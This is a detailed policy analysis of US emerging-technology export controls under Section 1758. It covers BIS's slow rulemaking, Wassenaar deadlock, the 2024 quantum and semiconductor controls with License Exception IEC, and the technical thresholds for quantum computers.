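The Emerging Technology Division at BIS identifies and analyzes candidate technologies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division*, its staff use intelligence reports and global trade data to assess how mature a technology is, whether the United States leads in it, where its supply chain runs and who else can provide it. Trade data will contain little about a device that nobody sells yet, so the division has to rely more on intelligence and outside experts for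 the earliest technologies.

Many of those experts sit on the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee. Congress told BIS to have an existing committee identify technologies that might develop over the next five or ten years. BIS may also ask it to track foreign ownership, the mixing of government and private money, and attempts to hide ownership. Under the section, the committee should meet at least every 120 days, and at least half its members should have security clearances so that officials can share classified findings with them. Both provisions use the word "should", and Rafaelof found that the committee did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020, almost two years after the law passed.

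The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC)* lists ten members. Six are university professors or deans, and four work for General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Qualcomm and Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. People in such jobs know what is technically possible, but some work for companies that could lose sales because of a new control or gain from one that restricted a competitor.

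The decisions involve more agencies. Pelter described working groups, organized with the National Security Council, that bring together the four main departments and agencies that fund or conduct the relevant research.

### What slows a control, and what protects research

Much of the delay comes before BIS can start writing a rule. Agencies that fund research understand the science but often have no experience with export controls, as Pelter noted, and the licensing agencies have the opposite problem. Together they have to estimate what foreign laboratories can do and what a control would achieve. Pelter added that this takes longer when a technology is still theoretical and nobody knows which breakthroughs will be viable.

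Public comment adds further delay and gives companies advance warning that they would not get from a 0Y521 entry. Wolf also sees a longer-term risk that companies will move the work abroad if officials reveal too early what they plan to control.

The duty to approach the multilateral regimes need not delay a control, since BIS can impose it before the State Department proposes it to them. But officials must consider whether a control would be effective, and Congress declared in the 2018 act's statement of policy that multilateral controls are the most effective. BIS therefore has a reason to wait for other countries. Pelter said the bureau preferred the multilateral route where a technology was clearly available abroad, and Hanke estimated that a new Wassenaar control takes two to three years. Wolf considers the dilemma real, and thinks unilateral controls usually backfire eventually because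 foreign competitors spend the extra income on research.

BIS can avoid the procedure that Congress designed for new technologies in Section 1758. As Akin Gump stressed, the section leaves the government's other export control powers intact. Officials may find those powers more convenient when they want to act quickly.

The exclusion for fundamental research is in BIS's own regulations, not in Section 1758. Akin Gump noted that the 2018 act did not require BIS to change that exclusion and left it free to amend most of its definitions. The section does require officials to consider how controls could harm American development of a technology, and it gives researchers a chance to comment. A laboratory can use the comment period to show that a proposed threshold would catch harmless experiments, and officials have to hear such objections even when they would prefer to move faster.

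## What has the Section 1758 process produced, and why has it been slow?

Between May 2019 and September 2024, BIS issued at least seven rules with controls that it linked to Section 1758. Each of those controls came from an agreement with other governments, and most covered things companies could already make or buy. BIS never published the general list of emerging and foundational technologies that many people in Congress expected. It sent another Section 1758 rule to the White House for review in June 2026 but had not announced it by mid-November.

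### Two requests for advice

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the process on November 19, 2018, three months after the act became law, by publishing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which agencies use to collect ideas before they have a rule to propose. *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (BIS, 2018) lists 14 categories in which officials hoped to find specific technologies to control: biotechnology, AI and machine learning, navigation and timing, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, quantum information and sensing, logistics, additive manufacturing (3D printing), robotics, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonics, advanced materials and advanced surveillance.

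BIS gave examples for most categories. It listed eleven for AI, including computer vision, speech recognition and, last, "AI chipsets". For microprocessors, it listed "Systems-on-Chip" and "Stacked Memory on Chip". Its only example of advanced computing was "Memory-centric logic", meaning chips that process data in or near the memory that holds it. For quantum technology, it listed computing, encryption and sensing. BIS did not mention photonic or neuromorphic processors, but it could still have considered them because it called the categories representative.

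The categories were areas for officials to examine and did not specify which technologies to control. "Natural language processing", for example, covers both spam filters and tools for sorting intercepted messages. BIS therefore asked the public how to define an emerging technology, how far other countries had developed the ones it had named, and at what stage of development a control would make sense. Congress had told BIS to answer much the same questions. BIS said it expected the process to lead to new entries on the Commerce Control List, but it did not promise a separate list of emerging technologies.

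Companies and universities had 30 days to reply. Some asked for more time, and the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline from December 19 to January 10, 2019. It received 246 responses, according to Rafaelof.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not take up foundational technologies until August 27, 2020, two years after the act, when it published *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies*. It proposed to review items that it controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons or not at all. Its examples included chipmaking equipment and associated software, lasers, sensors and underwater systems, all of which it thought could help military innovation in China, Russia or Venezuela.

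BIS also suggested that if foreign buyers keep trying to get an item illegally, their countries' armed forces may depend on it. This test works well for a mature product, but smugglers have little interest in something that exists only as a laboratory prototype. In both notices, BIS said it did not want to extend its authority to fundamental research.

### Seven rules

The table lists the controls by the date BIS published them. BIS does not grade technologies by maturity, so the last column is a rough judgment.

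| Published | What BIS controlled | Who agreed to it | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Five items, including underwater sound sensors and encryption meant to resist quantum computers | Wassenaar, December 2018 | Mostly existing products, though the encryption still lacked a US standard |
| June 2020 | 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons | Australia Group, February 2020 | Known chemicals and commercial equipment |
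| October 2020 | Six items, including software for the most advanced chip masks, phone forensics tools and suborbital craft | Wassenaar, December 2019 | In use or close to it |
| October 2021 | Software for machines that assemble DNA | Australia Group, 2021 | In use |
| August 2022 | Two chip materials, software for designing GAAFET chips, and an engine technology | Wassenaar, December 2021 | Mixed, with some still experimental |
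| January 2023 | Four marine toxins | Australia Group, July 2022 | Natural substances that had become easier to make |
| September 2024 | Quantum computing, GAAFET know-how and other items | A group of like-minded countries | Quantum computing early, other items closer to market |

The count leaves out two controls that a reader might expect. BIS issued the 2020 control on geospatial software under different powers. In January 2025, its *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) covered two types of biotechnology equipment, one that sorts and measures cells and one that identifies molecules by mass. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, describes the equipment controls as driven by national security and does not connect them with Section 1758.

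Counting technologies instead of rules gives a larger but less meaningful total, because the 24 items of June 2020 would count many times more than quantum computing.

None of the seven rules left the United States controlling a technology alone, although Congress had allowed BIS to impose unilateral controls. The government had said publicly in 2018 that the technologies it was looking for might not yet be on any international list, but the process mostly attached the Section 1758 label to items that an international regime had just agreed to control.

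Some of these controls would probably have existed without Section 1758, because the United States normally adopts what the regimes agree. Rafaelof noted that the June 2020 items had no direct connection to the categories in the 2018 notice and came from ongoing talks in the Australia Group. But Section 1758 did affect the order in which BIS issued controls. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, BIS published four items from a longer set of Wassenaar changes in the August 2022 rule because they met the Section 1758 criteria, and left the rest for a later rule.

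That rule also covered technologies closer to the research stage than those in the earlier rules. The two chip materials were gallium oxide and diamond, which can handle higher voltages and temperatures than silicon, but few companies used them in commercial chips. The engine technology was pressure-gain combustion, an experimental way of burning fuel that raises the gas's pressure and could save fuel.

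### Four toxins in eight months

BIS came closest to acting alone with four marine toxins. On May 23, 2022, it proposed unilateral controls on brevetoxins, gonyautoxins, nodularins and palytoxin, which no export control regime listed. Algae, bacteria and corals make these toxins. Palytoxin particularly worried officials because it survives heat and can harm people who inhale it.

The public had until June 22 to comment. In early July the Australia Group met in Paris and added the same four toxins to its own list, so the controls were multilateral by the time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made them final on January 17, 2023. BIS reported only two sets of comments in *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). One was about whether the control would also cover the genes that encode the toxins. The other was about patents and COVID vaccines,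 which were unrelated to the proposal.

The whole process took just under eight months. Officials knew which substances worried them and could name a military danger. The controls fit into an existing entry, and other governments already controlled similar poisons. A new kind of computing device would have few of these advantages.

### What stalled and what ran late

In October 2021 BIS asked for comments on brain-computer interfaces, one of the 14 categories from 2018. These devices read signals from the brain or send signals into it. Five years later, no control on them appears in the record of Section 1758 rules. Officials have not entirely dropped the subject. In June 2026 BIS's website still listed human-machine interfaces among the technologies on a White House list of critical fields, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB*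 (2026).

BIS also did little to control surveillance software under Section 1758. It had named face and voice recognition in 2018, and in July 2020 it opened a separate inquiry into surveillance systems, partly because of their use against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Rafaelof found a year later that BIS had placed several surveillance companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named buyers, but had not controlled the newer software itself. The October 2020 rule did cover one kind of software for monitoring communications.

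The separate effort on foundational technologies stalled. BIS received 54 comments and had published nothing further by June 2021. In May 2022 it stopped distinguishing between emerging and foundational technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2022), the proposal on toxins, explains that a technology can be foundational at a company that already uses it in production and emerging at competitors that are still developing it. BIS admitted that sorting technologies into the two groups had sometimes delayed controls, and said the government's resources were better used to identify important technologies.

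The DNA software control was late. BIS proposed it in November 2020 and completed it in October 2021, after the Australia Group had agreed to it. Quantum computing took the longest, as BIS named it in November 2018 and controlled it almost six years later.

The rule that BIS sent to the White House on June 4, 2026, is titled "Critical Technologies Controls". The government's regulatory agenda describes it only as making changes based on Section 1758, so outsiders don't know what it covers. White House review was much quicker for two recent rules. According to the blog Chemical Facility Security News, review took nine weeks for the September 2024 rule, from June 11 to August 13 (*OMB Approves New BIS IFR on Advanced Technology Export Controls*, 2024), and eleven weeks for the final laboratory equipment rule (*OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule*, 2025).

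The 2026 rule does not appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), which runs to November 16, more than five months after the review began. Its absence isn't conclusive, because the page omits some rules, such as a January 2026 change for civil drones. But it would be odd for BIS to leave out a new set of technology controls.

Officials are still looking for candidates for control. In May, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited people to send the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee suggestions for technologies "that are not currently controlled, but should be."

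### The criticism and BIS's answer

The best-known criticism came in June 2021 from Emma Rafaelof, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study how trade with China affects security. Rafaelof wrote that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities" because it had not completed lists of emerging and foundational technologies. Without those lists, American companies could keep exporting items that might later need a license, and CFIUS could not tell which investments in start-ups required a filing.

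Parts of this criticism were too harsh. Rafaelof counted the June 2020 controls as a partial step but left out the Wassenaar rules of May 2019 and October 2020. Rafaelof also wrote elsewhere in the paper that BIS had not yet created its first control on an emerging technology.

The evidence of harm was also weak. Foreign direct investment in the United States fell by 37.7 percent in 2019, and Rafaelof thought uncertainty about the coming rules might have contributed. But investment was also falling in many other countries, and Rafaelof acknowledged that the decline probably had several causes. CFIUS could also act without a list in at least some cases. In May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic suits, from entering a joint venture with Chinese investors, although BIS had not listed the technology under Section 1758.

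Rafaelof's complaint that BIS had never explained its method was better supported. Nobody outside the government could tell how officials used the comments they received or how other agencies contributed. By June 2021, the 19-member advisory committee had met three times under its new mandate but had published no conclusions. The Commerce Department had not asked it for a report on any particular technology.

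Congress was still concerned four years later about how quickly BIS could identify and control new technologies, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025). Senator Charles Schumer, the minority leader, had asked GAO to examine BIS's resources.

BIS told GAO that it had built the work into its existing processes. A steering committee with members from the State, Defense and Energy departments leads the search and develops the technical limits for possible controls. BIS then consults the public on particular proposals and works with Wassenaar and the Australia Group. Pelter had argued something similar in 2021.

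This fairly describes most of the seven rules. BIS was controlling specific items, usually through the regimes, while its critics waited for a general list. But it is a weaker defense of the record on early-stage technology, because a regime may have no control for such technology until it matures. BIS also told GAO that it had sent Congress ten reports on Section 1758 since 2018. The reports are due every 180 days, so about thirteen had come due by the time GAO published its audit.

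### Definitions and objections

BIS has admitted that the undefined terms caused some delay. They can't have been the main problem, because BIS issued four rules before May 2022 without defining either term and has issued only three in the four and a half years since it dropped the distinction. Work on two of those three began before the change or alongside it. Wassenaar members had agreed to control the August 2022 items in December 2021, and BIS proposed the toxin controls in the same document that merged the categories.

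Industry and universities objected strongly to the broad 2018 categories, and their objections probably pushed BIS toward narrow entries. A control on "robotics" would have affected thousands of harmless products and research projects, while a control on four toxins drew one relevant comment. Narrow entries are easier to defend, but officials need far more technical knowledge to write them and must repeat the work for each technology. The comment periods themselves lasted only weeks, so they explain very little of the delay.

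It is harder to say whether objections also stopped particular proposals. Brain-computer interfaces have obvious medical uses, and doctors and companies had good reason to worry about a control. But their military value was still mostly a forecast, so BIS might have dropped the idea even if nobody had complained.

### Waiting for Wassenaar

Many of the technologies that BIS has controlled under Section 1758 came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agreed to control 15 of them at their meetings in 2018, 2019 and 2021. BIS then took five to ten months to put each set into American law. The members held no plenary in 2020 because of the pandemic, so they had one fewer opportunity to agree on controls.

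The need for consensus limited what could get onto the regime's list, because it gave the American government reason to propose items that other governments already understood and considered dangerous. This helps explain why the early controls covered so many existing products. Agreement became much harder after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the items in the September 2024 rule were not on the list when BIS controlled them.

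Wassenaar's rules can explain why a multilateral control took years, but BIS could have acted alone in the meantime. It chose not to, and the risk of helping foreign competitors was a reasonable argument for that choice.

### The same number of staff

The Export Administration part of BIS writes rules and reviews license applications. It had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024, according to GAO. Over roughly the same period its work grew considerably:

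| | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 |
| Requests to classify an item | 5,577 | 3,700 |

BIS's overall budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and rose by about half after inflation. The bureau gained 182 positions, but 104 of them went to a new office that protects American communications networks and technology from foreign suppliers, and most of the others went to enforcement. BIS used much of the extra money it received in 2022 and 2023 to enforce controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

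GAO did not count the people working on Section 1758, so these figures don't directly show that a staff shortage delayed any particular control. BIS couldn't show how many staff it needed either. It had last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and officials could not confirm that anyone had used it after fiscal year 2017. In its 2021 budget request, BIS asked for five more positions to review emerging and foundational technologies, according to Rafaelof. Even if Congress had granted all five, they would have been few for 14 fields of science.

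The same office nevertheless produced long and difficult rules, such as the chip controls of October 2022, when the government gave them priority. Its staff could presumably have written an entry for brain-computer interfaces if its leaders had wanted one badly enough, though probably not while also writing the chip controls.

### The turn to chips

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, the equipment to make them and items for supercomputers. It had raised these subjects in earlier notices, with "AI chipsets" in 2018 and chipmaking equipment in 2020, but it did not present the rule as a Section 1758 control. BIS put the restrictions in force and asked for comments at the same time, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later.

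Rafaelof noted in 2021 that academic experts preferred controls on chipmaking equipment to controls on AI chips, because the chips had wider commercial uses. A national commission on AI had recommended restricting only certain uses of high-end chips. The government eventually controlled both the equipment and the chips. By then AI chips were a large and growing business, and officials could describe them by measured performance, so they did not need a special process for technologies whose value was still uncertain.

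The Bureau of Industry and Security has since focused much of its attention on chip controls. It revised them in 2023, issued and then abandoned a worldwide licensing system in 2025, and changed its policy on sales to China in January 2026. In November 2026 it added rules on remote access to chips and new license requirements for exports to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. Some of the same officials would have had to work on any new Section 1758 entry.

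This can't explain the slow start, since BIS had four years before the October 2022 rule. It better explains the period after January 2023, when the toxins became the last Section 1758 control to be adopted through a regime.

The slowdown since 2025 has other causes too. Miller & Chevalier found BIS relatively inactive from the start of that year to mid-2026 and pointed to heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown. BIS received $44 million more for fiscal year 2026, with enforcement as a main purpose, and began hiring agents and overseas officers. It has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

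The Commerce Department has also been engaging less with industry, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026). That could hurt Section 1758 more than most of BIS's work, because the search for early technologies relies heavily on outside experts.

The process has been slow for different reasons at different times. From 2018 to 2022, the best explanation is that BIS preferred to control specific items and seek international agreement, and had too few staff to also search widely. After that, chips and Russia took priority, and agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement became harder to reach. The confusion over terms added to the delay for a while but doesn't explain much by itself.

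### What to count

Section 1758 never required a public list of emerging technologies, though critics asked for one. Such a list could easily have gone out of date, as the Militarily Critical Technologies List had.

Investors and start-ups had a better reason to want one, because it would have helped them identify which deals required a CFIUS filing. For a time, BIS met this need by labeling new entries "emerging technologies" so that companies would know the items counted as critical technologies, as a law firm explained on JD Supra. The label made little difference for items from Wassenaar or the Australia Group, because CFIUS law already treats those as critical technologies under another heading. It would matter most for a unilateral control, but BIS has not kept one under Section 1758.

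The number of entries is also a poor measure. BIS can raise it by relabeling items that a regime has already approved, and more entries are not an improvement if they cover harmless research. The January 2023 rule that added the four toxins also removed cholera toxin, which scientists now use widely in medical research and had never been a major focus of weapons programs. That removal was useful, but a count of new controls would not include it.

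Measuring how long BIS takes to control a specific risk after officials recognize it would be more informative. From the first public notice, BIS took eight months to control the toxins, eleven months to control the DNA software if measured from the 2020 proposal, and almost six years to control quantum computing. But BIS rarely reveals when officials first recognized a risk, and the time they spend deciding whether to propose a control may be the longest part of the delay.

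## How did the September 2024 rule proceed without consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement?

The United States and its partners each wrote broadly similar controls into their own law without waiting for Wassenaar to list the items. BIS published the American version on September 6, 2024, as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments. The rule requires a license to export each item worldwide, except to countries that have adopted equivalent controls on that item.

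### Russia's veto

Hogan Lovells' law firm alert *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. EMSNow's electronics trade report *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) calls progress on new dual-use listings "effectively stalled". The members negotiate in confidence, so outsiders can't check which proposals Russia blocked or what reasons it gave. BIS did not mention Russia in explaining its rule and wrote only that the regime had not yet adopted the controls. Because the regime decides by consensus, the other members also have no obvious way to remove Russia.

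Despite the deadlock, the regime's members can apparently still agree on some changes, but not on several of the new technologies that the Western members most want to control. The EU's 2025 update included changes that Wassenaar's members had agreed in 2024, as Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* (2025) notes, and its 2026 update included decisions from 2025.

There is little sign that this had changed by late 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) shows that a further revision of the EU list, which took effect on November 20, added more chipmaking equipment and electronics to the EU's 500 series. The EU uses that series for items that lack consensus in the regimes, and it would probably not keep extending it if it expected Wassenaar to list the items soon.

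### The 900 series and the worldwide license

*Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added 18 entries to the Commerce Control List and revised nine. The new entries cover quantum computers and their components, know-how for gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs), metal 3D printers, coatings for turbine engines, scanning electron microscopes and software for reverse-engineering chips. All 18 are in the 900 series, numbers 900 to 979, which BIS uses for controls shared with partner countries.

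The numbering has exceptions. BIS put some new controls on etching and mask equipment into 3B001, an older entry for chipmaking tools, because it thought a separate entry would confuse people. Several other revisions only added cross-references. Another deleted an old control on neural network chips because BIS considered it unnecessary now that a newer entry, 3A090, covers AI chips.

BIS based the license requirement mainly on national security and regional stability. It does not usually combine the two for items related to conventional weapons, because a regime has already agreed to those controls unanimously. No regime had agreed to these controls, so BIS added regional stability as a separate ground. Exporters need the same license either way, but the addition matters more to investors, because the CFIUS law treats items controlled for regional stability as critical technologies even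 when no regime has listed them.

The requirement is unusually broad and applies even to Canada, which BIS exempts from most of its controls. Exporters can use only five license exceptions: the new one for partner countries, and parts of those for temporary exports, replacement parts, government use, and certain technology and software.

When an exporter needs a license, BIS presumes approval for most Wassenaar members and other close partners, presumes denial for countries such as China and Russia, and decides case by case for the rest. In a case-by-case review, officials ask whether the export could destabilize the buyer's region or strengthen the military of a country that faces a presumption of denial. BIS could therefore deny a license to send a quantum device to Thailand if officials expect the device, or what the buyer learns from it, to end up in China.

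The rule took effect immediately, but BIS gave companies shipping quantum items to most Wassenaar members 60 days to comply. They could use the time to apply for licenses and change their internal procedures.

### License Exception IEC

The exception for partner countries, License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), depends on a table that BIS keeps on its website. Each row lists an item and the countries eligible to receive it without a license. To be listed for an item, a country must control it with technical limits that substantially match the American ones. A country can therefore qualify for quantum computers but not for the refrigerators that cool them.

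The first version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) listed eight countries besides the United States. The bureau had added six more by December 2, 2024.

| Item | Eligible on September 6, 2024 | Added by December 2, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers (4A906) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia |
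| GAAFET know-how (3E905) | The same seven | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia |
| Cryogenic cooling systems (3A904) | Germany, Italy, UK | Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Metal 3D printers (2B910) | Italy, UK | Finland, Netherlands, Norway |

Only Italy, the UK, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands qualified for every item. The first version also included Japan, but only for certain etching equipment and its software. South Korea, Sweden and Belgium were in neither version.

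Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) calls this arrangement a "new plurilateral control regime". "Regime" may overstate it, because BIS decides which countries qualify by comparing their laws with its own, whereas Wassenaar has a plenary and a common list.

The exception gives governments an incentive to match the American controls, because their companies and laboratories can then buy American items without waiting for a license and trade those items among themselves without asking BIS. The incentive is fairly modest for a close ally, since BIS would presume approval of a license anyway. When BIS added Denmark and Finland and widened Japan's eligibility in September 2024, it estimated in *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) that exporters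 would make 50 fewer submissions. But the exception matters more when licensing is slow, and Miller & Chevalier found that BIS processed applications more slowly from the start of 2025 to mid-2026.

It is hard to tell how many governments the incentive persuaded. Six countries joined the table within three months, but BIS had written the controls after long discussions with its partners, and several of the six were probably already preparing their own.

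### One refrigerator, four destinations

Suppose a company in Colorado makes a cryogenic refrigerator that meets the description in 3A904, and four laboratories order one.

The first buyer is in Britain, which is listed in the row for 3A904, so the company needs no license as long as the buyer is not on a restricted-party list. The company enters the code C70 in its electronic export filing to claim the exception, as the filing notice *New BIS License Type C70* (2024) explains. If the British laboratory later sells the refrigerator to a laboratory in Finland, the same exception covers the sale. A sale to South Korea would need BIS's permission, even though the refrigerator is already outside the United States.

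The second laboratory is in South Korea, a Wassenaar member that is not in the table, so the company has to apply for and receive a license before it can ship. It will probably get one, because BIS presumes approval.

The third is in Japan, and the company needs a license there too. The table lists Japan for quantum computers but not for cooling systems. An American company could send a Japanese customer a complete controlled quantum computer under the exception, but it would have to apply for a license to sell the cooling system separately.

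The fourth is at a civilian university in China, so BIS would review the license application under a presumption of denial. The partners' own controls matter because a Chinese buyer could try suppliers in other countries.

### Who matched, and when

Several partners acted before the United States. Spain issued its national controls in May 2023 and France followed in February 2024. British controls took effect in April 2024 and Canadian ones in July. BIS added other countries to its table after judging that their controls were in place, so the table gives only the latest date by which each could have acted. Japan had matched the quantum computer and GAAFET controls by September 17, 2024, and Norway had matched the whole set by November 1, as had the Netherlands by December 2.

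Several EU member states adopted their own control lists, which could differ in language, legal form and coverage. Hogan Lovells names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among these states. EU law slightly reduces the differences by allowing one member state to require authorization for items on another's national list. But member states do not have to use that power, so a company might have been refused a license in France while its subsidiary in another member state needed none.

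The European Commission closed much of the gap in 2025 by adding the items to the common EU list. The additions included quantum computers, cryogenic electronics and cooling systems, and chipmaking equipment. The member states had unanimously endorsed the new commitments on May 23, according to the compliance site ChemRadar's *Update to the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items*. The Commission adopted the update on September 8 and, after the European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, published the list on November 14. The new controls took effect the next day. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the update covered both regime decisions and risks on which the regimes could not agree unanimously.

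The EU list applies directly in all 27 member states, including those that had never written their own controls, so many more countries now control the technologies. The UK added similar 500-series entries on December 16, 2025, which broadly aligned its list with the EU's.

The American table doesn't seem to have been updated to match, as the latest version in the public record is dated December 2, 2024. Belgium now has to control quantum computers under EU law, but an American exporter who relies on that version still needs a license to send one there. Sweden also had a national list but was not in the table, either because it acted later or because BIS did not consider its controls equivalent.

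### An interim rule two years on

The rule is still in force as an interim rule. On December 27, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected several mistakes, including wrong cross-references and a missing anti-terrorism license requirement for one of the quantum materials. The corrections did not change the technical limits or the overall design.

BIS once planned to issue a final rule in September 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The Commerce Department's mid-2026 agenda still listed the final rule among those the department expected to issue within a year, according to the firm's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. BIS had not announced a final rule by mid-November 2026.

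The delay has left a minor legal uncertainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has publicly told exporters that Norway, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia qualify. But a regulation that relies on an outside document normally names a particular version of it, and BIS amended this one in October 2024 to name the table of September 17, which does not include those countries. The regulation still named that version at the end of 2025. BIS is unlikely to punish exporters for relying on its public statements, but a cautious lawyer would want the regulation updated.

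A second set of partner controls has stalled. In 2025 BIS planned to add certain metal powders for 3D printing, some electronics with reprogrammable chips, network surveillance systems, and equipment that deposits tungsten or ruthenium on chips. It aimed to issue the rule that July, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). By mid-2026 the Commerce Department had moved the rule to its long-term list, which is for rules it doesn't expect to act on for at least a year. The EU added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium in November 2026. The United States may now be behind its partners on at least some of these items.

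The same agenda shows that BIS has withdrawn its planned rule on brain-computer interfaces.

Section 1758 gives a regime three years to list a proposed technology, and that period has not ended. BIS acknowledged in the rule that the United States must seek to have the items added to the regime's list. If the State Department proposed them when the rule appeared, the period would end in September 2027.

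### Speed against comment and uniformity

The main benefit of the new method was that the United States could impose the controls without acting alone or needing Russia's agreement. A Wassenaar listing normally takes two to three years, and with Russia voting, it might never have happened. The new method was still not especially quick. BIS issued its rule almost six years after naming quantum computing as a candidate for control, and 16 months after Spain issued its own. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, argued that aligned controls make it much harder for adversaries to develop and use these technologies in threatening ways, the American Institute of Physics reported in its science policy news.

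The public had no chance to comment on a draft of the rule. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal first. Section 1758 does call for public notice and comment, but BIS's 2018 request for comments had asked about quantum computing only as a broad category. BIS put the exact limits into force and gave the public until November 5, 2024, to respond. Companies that followed British and French law had some warning, because both countries had published similar limits months earlier, but a university laboratory with one export control officer probably wasn't tracking French ministerial orders.

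BIS limited the damage by postponing the most sensitive decision. It issued a general license so that quantum companies would not need individual licenses for their Chinese and other restricted foreign staff, and it asked what would happen if it later removed the general license. This was a sensible use of comments after the fact, but it would have been more convincing if BIS had answered them. Two years later, BIS has not issued the final rule in which it would normally respond.

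The mistakes corrected in December 2024 are weak evidence that publishing a draft first would have produced a better rule. They were mostly clerical, and the missing anti-terrorism requirement made little difference because two other grounds already required a license for every country. The stronger argument for a draft is that researchers could have tested the technical limits against their own equipment before the rule became binding.

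BIS has since used the same procedure for a rule unrelated to an agreed partner list. According to the bureau, its November 2026 restrictions on AI chips and remote access to them took effect on publication, followed by a 60-day comment period. BIS therefore seems to put rules into effect before taking comments as much out of habit as in response to the deadlock in Wassenaar.

Differences between national texts may be a more lasting problem than the missing draft. Wassenaar members work from one agreed text, even if they adopt it at different times. The partners have no public common text, and their numbering already differs. The American list puts cryogenic chips in the 900 series, while European lists put them in the 500 series, which BIS uses for firearms and spacecraft. Companies can handle that with a conversion table. Differences in substance are more serious because a buyer can look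 for the country with the narrowest wording. For cryogenic electronics, the December 2024 table recognized Australia, Denmark, France, Japan and Slovenia for only one of the two types of device that the American entry covers.

The EU's common list has reduced the number of separate texts, but the European Commission was still publishing compilations of national lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Updating the controls will be harder, because each government will have to amend its own law when quantum computers improve and the limits need to change. Any government that lags could lose its place in the American table.

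## What do the 2024 quantum controls cover?

The controls cover quantum computers that reach certain combinations of size and accuracy, as well as the special chips, amplifiers, refrigerators, test equipment and purified materials that laboratories use to build them. They also cover some related software and know-how. Several leading machines of 2024 and 2025 fell just short of the thresholds for complete computers, but the controls on parts and materials apply to products that laboratories already buy.

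### Qubits, gates and errors

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. Engineers have made physical qubits from small superconducting circuits, single charged atoms held in traps, and electron spins in silicon, among other things.

A program on such a machine is a series of gates, which are controlled changes to one or two qubits. Two-qubit gates are harder to get right. A controlled-NOT gate, or C-NOT, flips one qubit only if the other is 1. A programmer can build any quantum program from C-NOTs and one-qubit gates.

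Quantum gates fail far more often than transistors do. If failures are independent, a program with 1,000 gates has a 37 percent chance of finishing without a failure when the error rate is 0.1 percent per gate. The chance rises to 90 percent at an error rate of 0.01 percent and falls to less than one in 20,000 at 1 percent.

Many useful programs would need millions of gates or more, so engineers want to combine many physical qubits into one "logical" qubit and correct errors as the program runs. This works only if the physical qubits' error rate is already low enough, below roughly 1 percent for the best-studied method.

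### Size and accuracy together

The entry for complete quantum computers, 4A906.a, lists eight size ranges. A computer needs a license if its average C-NOT error is at or below the limit for its range.

| Physical qubits | C-NOT error at or below | Failures per 10,000 gates |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% | 40 |
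| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 2,000 or more | Any error | Any number |

The Bureau of Industry and Security combined the number of qubits with their error because either measure alone can mislead. The number of qubits shows how well a company can design, manufacture and connect the parts of a large system, while the error shows how good the qubits are. A small machine with excellent gates may be easier to expand into a powerful computer than a large machine with poor ones, but a limit based only on the number of qubits would not cover the small machine.

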